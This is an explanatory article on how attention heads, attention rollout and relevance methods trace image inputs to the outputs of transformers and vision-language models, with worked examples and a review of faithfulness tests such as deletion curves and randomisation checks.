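# Attention flow, relevance scores and single-head analysis: tracing inputs to outputs in transformers

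## Image tokens, attention heads and paths through a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer, letting information pass between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models and many systems that process images. Each input vector represents a token, such as a piece of a word or a small square of an image. A vision-language model is a language model that also receives tokens made from an image and generates text about the image.

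Suppose a transformer classifies a photograph as "dog". An attribution is a set of scores, one per input, meant to show which parts of the photograph led to that output. Researchers compute attributions in several ways, and the methods do not all measure the same thing. To understand how they differ, one needs to know how the model processes a patch of the image to produce its output.

### From pixels to image tokens

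Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied an almost unmodified transformer to images. Their vision transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels. It flattens each patch's pixel values into a vector and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to give it the size the network uses throughout. Then it adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

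A vision-language model usually feeds the output of such a vision transformer, called the vision encoder, into a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA, in which a learned matrix converts each encoder vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the resulting vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the text. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and raises the image resolution to 336 × 336 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, each image becomes a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 image tokens. An image token can also cover several patches. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patches, so a 448-pixel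 image becomes 256 tokens.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical input layout: a marker for the user's turn, the image tokens, the question ("What is the main object in the image?"), and then the word "ASSISTANT" followed by a colon. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at that colon, so tracing the answer backward starts at the last position, after the last layer.

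Some newer models add image information at several points, which makes it harder to trace an output back to the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three intermediate levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the vectors at the image positions in the first three layers of the language model. The image therefore enters four times, and a method that stops at the language model's input covers only the first entry. How much this omission matters depends on the model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recolouring one object in a photograph at some entries but not others, then asking for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the main entry altered 65–74% of the answers, and changing the later entries altered none. In DeepStack, the model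 that introduced the design, changing the later entries altered 63% and changing the main entry altered 5%.

### Inside one layer

A standard transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and only attention carries information from one position to another. It does so through attention heads, several units that work in parallel. From the vector at each position a head computes three new vectors with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every source position. A large dot product means that the two match well. The head then turns these scores into shares:

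A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and d is the number of components in each. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so every row of A holds positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and training hardly makes progress when softmax receives very large scores.

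The entries of A are the attention weights. What the head delivers is

O = AV

where the rows of V are the value vectors. Row i of O is a weighted sum: each source's value vector, scaled by the weight that position i gives it. The weight fixes the scaling and the value vector supplies the content, and for attribution the difference is large. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero delivers next to nothing. (Some tokens, known as attention sinks, regularly draw high weights while contributing little.)

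Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that once the tokens outnumber the dimensions of a head's value vectors by more than one, infinitely many weight tables A generally produce exactly the same output O. With that many tokens, the value vectors must be linearly dependent, so some changes to the weights cancel out. In the simplest case, two positions have identical value vectors, and shifting weight between them does not change the output. Heads in the original transformer had 64 dimensions, and a LLaVA-1.5 image alone supplies 576 tokens, so this condition is easily met. The weights the model computes are still a fact about the model, but different weights do not necessarily produce different outputs.

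Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results. A head can therefore concentrate its attention on one patch and still add little to the sum. Averaging the attention weights over heads, a common simplification, treats all heads as if they contributed equally.

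Attention heads in the language model also apply a mask. Before the softmax, each head sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and information travels only forward in the sequence. If the image comes before the question, the image positions receive nothing from the question, and their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The vision encoder has no such mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

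The layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at the position. This residual connection lets the position keep its earlier content while taking on more. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them, and a second residual connection adds its result to the vector. The network is nonlinear and can amplify, suppress or recombine what attention brought in, and attention weights do not show these changes.

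This description fits most of the models in which researchers have tested attribution methods, but not every recent one. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, and only every fourth one uses full attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which requires less computation but produces no table of softmax weights to read.

### How content moves away from its patch

In the first layer of a transformer, the attention weight on a position is the weight on the input at that position. From the second layer on, the vector at each position also contains information from other positions, so the weight on it is no longer a weight on that input alone. For this reason, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argued in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that raw attention, the weights read directly from one layer or head, is unreliable as an explanation of the output.

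Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position is to small changes in every input token, as a share of the total sensitivity. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. Yet a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered the original token in 93% of cases at the last layer. These results are compatible because a vector can respond to dozens of tokens and still be recognisable as the vector of one of them. Sensitivity to small changes is also only a rough measure of how much content a vector holds.

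The evidence for images is more divided. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that patch vectors in a 12-layer vision transformer stay mostly local until the final layer, which blends them. After that layer, the choice of patch hardly affects classification. When they applied the classifier trained on the network's special summary token to single patches, without retraining, it averaged 75.75% accuracy, against 84.20% in normal use.

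Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large vision transformer have vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These tokens sit mostly in uniform background, where a patch resembles its neighbours and so adds little information. They hold less information than ordinary tokens about their own position, but more about the whole image. A linear classifier could identify the original position of an ordinary patch token 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a long-vector token. When given a single token to identify aircraft types, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy with a long-vector token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. The network had apparently reused blank patches to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced these tokens to a small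 set of neurons. If a heat map for such a model highlights a patch of empty sky, it may reflect this stored information rather than the sky itself.

A patch's position still seems a fair first guess at what its vector contains, though not a reliable one. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes experiments that replaced the image tokens over an object with an average token and counted how often the model then failed to identify the object. The results suggested that information about an object stays mainly in the region of its own tokens. Kim and colleagues, however, found that only some of the tokens over the object contributed to the answer, along with a few from the background.

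Inside the language model, image information also moves into the text tokens. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the vectors at selected positions with vectors from another run and scored how much this helped the model recover. At the earliest layer tested, replacing image positions scored 0.960, and replacing text positions had no positive effect. At layer 24, image positions scored 0.374 and text positions 0.364, so the words of the question were by then carrying almost as much usable image information as the image positions. The route also depends on the task. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the last position gets visual information directly from the image tokens when the model names an object, but for spatial relations it gets it from text tokens that picked it up in intermediate layers.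 In that second case, a researcher who looks only at the last position's weights on the image will miss most of the path the information took.

### Looking, reaching and contributing

It helps to keep apart three questions that a single heat map easily runs together.

Raw attention shows exactly where a head looks, because "looking" is just a name for the weights in A. These weights apply to positions in one layer, which hold whatever content has accumulated there by that point.

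Measuring how much of an input can reach the output position through attention requires following paths across layers. A patch passes content to a second position in one layer, and that position passes it on in the next. The number of paths grows quickly with depth. With 576 patches, three layers and no mask, 576² = 331,776 paths lead from any given patch to any given final position. Attention rollout and attention flow summarise these paths. Rollout multiplies the layers' attention-weight matrices, and flow treats the weights as pipe capacities. Neither method depends on the answer being explained, so for a fixed set of attention weights, each returns the same numbers whether the question is why the model favoured "dog" or why it did not favour "cat".

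Calculating how much an input contributed to a particular output requires the score of the chosen answer. Relevance scores and layer-wise relevance propagation work backward from that score to the inputs. Ablation removes an input and measures how the score changes. Unlike an attention weight, a contribution can be negative, as when an image patch showing whiskers makes "dog" less likely.

*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name for inspecting these models. The tool displays the raw attention of any head in any layer, and separately draws relevance maps for each word the model generates.

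### A small example with a dog and some grass

The methods can disagree even in a network with three tokens and two layers. P1 is a patch showing a dog, P2 is a patch of grass, and T is the position from which the model reads its answer. Each row below lists one position's weights on the three source tokens.

| Layer and head | Position being updated | P1 (dog) | P2 (grass) | T (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
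| Layer 1, all heads | P1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, all heads | P2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, all heads | T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, head a | T | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2, head b | T | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2, mean of a and b | T | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A language model's mask would produce the zeros in layer 1, since P1 comes first and has no earlier tokens to attend to. Layer 2 needs only the row for T because it is the last layer and the answer comes from T's position, so whatever P1 and P2 receive in that layer can't affect the answer.

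In layer 2, T attends mostly to P2, the position of the grass patch. Head a gives P2 a weight of 0.90, and the mean weight is 0.70. The vector at P2 is by then a mixture of grass and dog, because in layer 1 that position gave 0.9 of its attention to the dog patch and 0.1 to itself, and the residual connection added the result to the original grass vector.

Dog content can reach T in three ways. It can stay at P1 in layer 1 and move to T in layer 2, move to P2 in layer 1 and then to T in layer 2, or move to T in layer 1 and stay there. Grass content has only two routes because P1 takes nothing from P2. It can move from P2 to T in layer 2, or move to T in layer 1 and stay there. How much of each arrives depends on the attention weights, the value vectors, what the feed-forward network does in between, and how much credit one gives the residual connection for content that never moved.

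## How a claimed connection is tested

Ablation measures how much the answer at T depends on each patch by removing that patch and running the network again. Most tests of attributions build on this step.

### Removing one input at a time

The leave-one-out score of an input is the change in the output when that input alone goes:

LOO(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f is the score of the chosen answer. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a whole photograph, 0.30 without the dog patch, 0.88 without a grass patch and 0.93 without a patch showing a cat. The leave-one-out scores are 0.60 for the dog patch, 0.02 for the grass patch and −0.03 for the cat patch, so the cat patch slightly lowered the probability of "dog".

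Researchers can grade an attribution by comparing its order with the order of these scores. Rank correlation replaces the values in each list with their ranks and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for unrelated orders. If an attribution ranks the dog first, the cat second and the grass third, but the scores put the grass ahead of the cat, the correlation is 0.5. Ranks make it possible to compare attention weights with probabilities, but they discard the sizes of the scores. In an image with hundreds of patches, most have almost no effect, and the order among those can pull the correlation down even when an attribution finds the few that matter. *NObSP* (2026) uses a related measure, faithfulness correlation, for tables of data. It correlates the importance assigned to features with how much removing them changes the prediction.

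### Deletion, insertion and perturbation curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a deletion test that removes pixels cumulatively from the full image, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the attribution is right, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27. One can read this as about 27% of the pixels having to be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird, which would be exact if the probability fell from 1 to 0 in a single step. Some recent work combines the two tests; *For Those Who Believe in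 Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) tests relevance scores by masking pixels and measuring the model's accuracy over many images. Positive perturbation masks the most relevant pixels first, which should make accuracy fall fast. Negative perturbation masks the least relevant first, and accuracy should hold up. Each test's score is the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, attention rollout scored 20.05 on the positive test and 53.1 on the negative one. Raw attention from the last layer did worse on both, with 23.99 and 45.55. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) applies the same procedure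 to visual question answering, removing tokens in 10,000 samples.

All these curves depend only on the order of the scores. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that if a map wrongly gives the background positive scores, the positive test will not reveal the mistake as long as those scores stay below the object's. The negative test is more likely to reveal it. If a photograph contains a zebra and the question concerns another animal, negative scores on the zebra mean that the test removes it first, which leaves the evidence for the other animal intact.

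### When either of two patches is enough

Imagine a photograph cut into three patches: a dog's head, its tail and some grass. The model recognises a dog from the head or the tail alone. Let h and t be 1 when the head and tail are present and 0 when they are missing. The score for "dog" is

f = min(1, h + t)

The whole photograph scores 1. Removing either the head or the tail leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives all three patches a score of zero, although the answer depends entirely on two of them. Rank correlation with these scores is undefined because all three are equal.

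Gradients have the same problem. The formula is equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − h − t), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function is flat at h = t = 1, so its gradient there is zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, use the single-input version to show that a gradient can be zero for an input that matters. They reject tests based on marginal effects and prefer to measure the error between an attribution and the quantity it should account for. If that quantity is the total change from 1 to 0, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the head and tail have no error, but neither do 0.9 and 0.1, so their measure would not pick out the even split in this example.

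Cumulative removal does better, depending on the direction. The areas below come from joining the points of each curve with straight lines.

| Order of the patches | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Head, tail, grass | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Head, grass, tail | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Grass, head, tail | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second order ranks the tail below the grass. This worsens its result on the deletion test but not on the insertion test, where the score has already reached 1 once the head is in place.

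If the model needed both patches, so that f = h × t, leave-one-out would instead overcount their effect. Removing either patch would reduce f from 1 to 0, so each would get a score of 1, and the scores would add up to 2 for a total change of 1.

Real models have plenty of redundancy. Neighbouring patches often look alike, and a transformer adds more duplication as it copies image information to the words of the question. Attention heads can also perform the same function as one another, which is a reason to switch them off in sets.

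### What goes in the gap

A classifier usually needs a complete image, so removing a patch means painting over it. The altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in probability can reflect that difference as well as the missing information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For this reason, they used a blurred starting image for insertion. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

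The choice of fill can change which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a convolutional network, an image model built from small local filters, using 11 fills. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the fill, and was also unstable for a vision transformer. They proved that the best method depends on the fill even in a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best attributions are the gradient times the input, or an equivalent. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, which doesn't depend on the pixel's original value, so the plain gradient is among the best.

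Insertion rankings were steadier, but the reason is worrying: about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training example inside the network. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, because deletion starts from the real photograph, and adds that spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion.

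A generative model can paint in something more realistic, but it can also restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, Picard and colleagues explain, the generative model would replace the snow with more snow. Among the existing fills they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They consider the problem slightly better posed for vision transformers, where a patch is a well-defined unit. Some researchers average over fills, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, mean colour and blur. The average is less arbitrary than any one fill, but it hides cases where a method does well under one fill and badly under another.

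### Overlap with the object

Other tests compare an attribution with a hand-drawn mask around the object. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the mask, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. The simpler pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scored pixel falls inside a box around the object.

These tests measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether the model used it. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises cows by the grass. An accurate map would highlight the grass and fail the test, while a map that highlighted the cow would pass and hide the classifier's reliance on grass. Copying the mask would earn a perfect score without running the classifier.

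The pointing game is also easy to pass. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that a random point hit the box 61% of the time, because the objects were large and central. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by the gradient of the class score, hit the box every time on three of their eight models. But on those three models, the share of its total score that lay within the object's exact outline was between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

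### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. They kept the image fixed, replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that barely changes does not reflect what the model learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

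Some relevance methods still fail randomisation tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation whose maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image classifier were given random weights. The result of a test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with only positive values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different patches.

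Passing the randomisation check proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does very well on it, since two random maps have nothing in common. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake in an image, scrambling the layers above cannot make the output depend on it. In a network with residual connections, scrambling one layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the originals, because the connection carried information past the scrambled layer. Transformers have these connections in every layer, so a similar map after scrambling one layer is weak evidence against a method. In the same study, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation scored worse than gradient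 methods on the randomisation check, but better when the researchers covered parts of the image.

### How much the ranking depends on the test

Tests meant to measure faithfulness can give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that several popular measures correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another.

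Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight image models, using the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each model by their pointing-game scores and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and shuffled rankings gave 0. The correlation between the convolutional network and one model with linear attention was 0.17. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but 0.55 on the linear-attention model, below the score of a random point. The pointing game is a crude basis for a ranking, but Grad-CAM also did badly on the linear-attention model when they used exact outlines.

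Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. Every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.57). This result is better evidence about how the metric is commonly run than about the methods. Much of it may be explained by the settings, since each trial altered only 224 values in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, less than half a percent of it, and each image had only 20 trials.

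In May 2026, Jia, Zhao and Li varied the test itself in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four classifiers on wafer maps, small grids that show which chips on a silicon wafer have failed. They paired a vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) with attention rollout and the other three models with Grad-CAM. Over three training runs and 594 test samples per model, ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, and the others ranged from 0.432 to 0.525. The table gives deletion areas for one trained copy of each model, which they also tested under other conditions. RISE, the attribution method from Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image.

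| Model and usual method | Zero fill | Zero fill, random order | Blur fill | RISE, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 + CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

On the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, Grad-CAM did about as well as removing pixels at random. For ResNet18, it highlighted nearly the same upper-left area on every wafer. Rollout was far better than random with zero fill, but with blur its score rose to 0.693 and ResNet18 ranked first. Zero represents background in these maps, so zero fill erases a failed chip, while blur can spread a cluster of failures back into the removed area. Zero fill is therefore the more sensible choice here, though it too can produce wafers unlike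 any in the training data.

The first column compares models that are each paired with a method, so it can't show alone whether the model or the method is responsible for the differences. Two other results suggest that the method is. When RISE was used on every model, the differences almost vanished, and when Grad-CAM was used on ViT-Tiny, the deletion area was 0.492, close to random.

The order changed again on photographs of manufactured objects such as carpets and metal nuts. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion area of the four usual pairings, 0.770, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM on ResNet18. Yet its maps overlapped most with the hand-marked defects, with an intersection over union of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. These overlap scores are low partly because Jia and colleagues counted the highest-scoring half of each map as highlighted. If a defect covers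 10% of the image, even a map that ranks every defective pixel first scores only 0.2. The cause of the reversal is unclear because this part of the audit used one training run per model and ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate classifier.

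## What a single head's attention to the image shows

The simplest attribution for a vision-language model is a picture of one head's attention weights. It takes a single run of the model, without removing inputs or computing gradients.

### From a row of weights to a heat map

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads. To map one head's attention to an image, a researcher chooses a layer, a head in that layer and a text position, usually the last, because the mask lets it attend to everything before it. The head's row of weights for that position has one entry for each position in the sequence so far, and the researcher keeps the 576 entries that belong to image tokens. The tokens enter row by row, so the first 24 weights form the top row of a 24 × 24 grid, the next 24 form the second row, and so on. The researcher then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph,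 turns the weights into colours and lays them over the picture. Tools such as LVLM-Interpret automate these steps.

The attention map depends heavily on the choice of head and text position, and this model yields 1,024 different maps for every text position. The colours can also mislead. If the brightest colour always marks the largest weight in the map, a head that puts 1% of its attention on the image can produce the same picture as one that puts 60% there.

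In the example with the dog and the grass, head a's map has two cells, a faint one on the dog patch (0.05) and a bright one on the grass patch (0.90). The bright cell shows only that head a multiplies the value vector at P2 by 0.90 when it updates T in layer 2. This does not mean that grass supports the answer "dog", because the vector at P2 also contains dog content by layer 2, and that content may reach T through this cell. The map also does not show the length of the value vector, what head b adds, or whether the delivered content raises or lowers the score for "dog".

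### Measuring and ranking heads

One way to choose which of a thousand heads to study is to measure the share of each head's attention that falls on the image, which is the sum of its weights on all image tokens. Head a puts 0.05 of its attention on the dog patch and 0.90 on the rest of the image, so its share is 0.95. Head b puts 0.15 on the dog patch and 0.50 on the rest, so its share is 0.65. Ranking by share puts head a first, even though head b gives the dog patch three times as much weight.

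Shares in real models are much lower. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, examined LLaVA with 576 image tokens and 21 instruction tokens. An even spread would put about 96% of the attention on the image, but they found that the image tokens received little. In the deeper layers, much of the attention went to the start-of-sequence token, which carries almost no meaning. A head's share therefore has to be judged against those of other heads. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, averaged each head's share over 1,000 examples, sorted the heads by that average, and set a cut-off where the resulting curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cut-off was a share of 0.24.

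They also measured how concentrated a map is, using spatial entropy. This measure keeps the cells whose weight is above the map's mean and groups those that touch, diagonally or side by side. If group i contains a fraction pᵢ of the kept cells, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A single group of 40 cells has an entropy of 0. Splitting it into groups of 30 and 10 gives 0.56 with natural logarithms, and ten separate cells give 2.30. A low value means the highlighted cells form one or a few large groups, as they would if they covered an object. The entropy doesn't depend on where the groups are or how far each cell's weight exceeds the mean.

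### A few heads that locate objects

Kang and colleagues combined the two measures to search for heads that locate the object a phrase describes. Their examples came from RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with short phrases that each identify one object, such as "third from right" for a banana in a row. For each example, they skipped the first two layers, dropped heads below the cut-off, and recorded the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy. They then ranked the heads by how often they were recorded. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 came first, followed by head 13 of the same layer.

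This procedure never uses the object's true location, yet the maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in every model.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smoothed the maps of the top three heads, added them together, kept the cells above the mean and drew a box around the largest region. They counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. On RefCOCO's validation set, ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters located between 73.2% and 87.2% of the objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5%. Shikra-7B, a similar model trained specifically to produce boxes, scored 87.0%, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%.

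They varied the selection of heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B to see which parts of the procedure mattered:

| Basis for choosing heads | Same heads for every image | New choice for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share on the image | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Lowest spatial entropy | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Both | 87.2% | 67.4% |

Ranking heads only by their share of attention to the image failed badly, so the heads that attend most to the image are mostly not the ones that find the object. Choosing heads separately for each image also did worse, probably because a head's attention can form a tidy cluster in the wrong place on any one image. Using extra heads did not help either. In a related test of how well the method recovers an object's outline, the average score over the ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Averaging over all layers and heads gave a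 noisy map of little use for finding the object.

A researcher can therefore read an object's location from three heads. Kang and colleagues did not switch these heads off to test whether the model uses that location in its answer. Their results suggest caution, because on RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases, LLaVA-1.5-7B located 2.9% of the objects in its own answers, while the three heads located 82.3%. Part of this gap may come from the model's difficulty in writing coordinates, but Kang and colleagues also suggest that these heads may support ordinary text generation only indirectly.

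The maps can still help diagnose a mistake. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right, the map of one localising head covered both the third and the fourth. This suggests the model had trouble with counting or position rather than with recognising bananas, though a single case is weak evidence.

### Attention sinks among image tokens

Some bright cells in the attention map have little to do with the question. In *See What You Are Told*, the same team (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B that receive high attention weights from every text position. The same unrelated patches were bright whether the team read the weights from the word "knife" or "cup".

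These are attention sinks, which can be recognised by their fixed position or by their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors of sink tokens have very large values in components 1415 and 2533. The same is true of the marker that opens the sequence, and of the sinks in LLaMA-2, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5-7B is built. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two absolute values by the root mean square of the whole vector, and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. The vectors have 4,096 components, so at that threshold one component accounts for 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length, compared with 0.02% for an average component. The large values appear by the second layer and persist to the last.

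Blocking the text positions from attending to sinks barely changed performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it substantially. Sinks also added much less to the text positions than other image tokens did when the calculation included both the attention weights and the vectors they scale.

Sinks are hard to identify by location. In photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard dataset with outlined objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

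A sink can make a head score well on both of the measures used to find localising heads, even when the head has picked out nothing in the photograph. Suppose a head puts 0.24 of its attention on one sink and spreads another 0.06 evenly over the other 575 image tokens. Its share is 0.30, which passes the cut-off of 0.24. The mean weight is 0.30/576, or about 0.0005, and only the sink exceeds it. The map therefore has a single group of one cell and a spatial entropy of 0, the best possible score. Counting how often a head scores well does not remove this problem, because such a head could score well on every image. The comparison with object outlines does show that the top-ranked heads are of a different kind.

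Kang and colleagues correct for this with the visual non-sink ratio, the fraction of a head's attention to the image that falls on tokens other than sinks. For the head just described, it is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. They first discarded heads that put less than 0.2 of their total attention on the image, then kept those whose ratio passed a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the task. In their examples, heads with a high ratio highlight patches relevant to the question, while heads with a low ratio have scattered attention maps.

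They also moved 60% of the attention on image and text sinks to the other image tokens. Doing this only in the selected heads raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image, from 84.8% to 85.9%. Doing it in all heads at once left the model unable to answer. One possible reason is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token holds information useful to that head. Putting the weight on a sink would then be harmless, while moving it elsewhere would bring in unwanted content.

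### When attention returns to the image

A model that reasons at length before answering may write hundreds of tokens, and its attention to the image changes as it writes. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied these changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. For each generated token, they averaged the share of attention on the image over all heads in the middle third of the layers. They avoided the lowest layers, where this share hardly varies from token to token, and the highest, where it depends strongly on the next word.

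Some questions need constant attention to the image, so the absolute share says little about when the model goes back to it. The team therefore compared the share s at each token with its average b over the preceding 16 tokens:

z = max(0, s − b)/b

A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 gives z = 0.5, and any fall gives 0. They rescaled these values within each response and called the peaks "visual revisits".

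To rank heads, they took the top tenth of positions by this measure and calculated each head's share of all the attention to the image. In every model, the top ten heads supplied at least 53% of it, though they were at most 4% of all heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, head 7 of layer 14 alone supplied 9.3%. The rankings were fairly stable between separately trained copies, with a rank correlation of at least 0.74.

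The 53% figure seems to describe models already trained with RECAP, the team's reinforcement learning method, which uses the revisits to decide how much credit earlier steps receive for a correct answer. The top ten heads account for 34% before reinforcement learning, 38% after a standard method called GRPO, and 54% after RECAP. About a third is therefore a better estimate for a model without this training, which is still a strong concentration.

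The ranking sums all of a head's attention to the image at the peaks, not just the increase that defines a peak, so a head whose attention to the image is always high would rank well even if it contributed nothing to the increase. The sum also includes attention to any attention sinks in the image.

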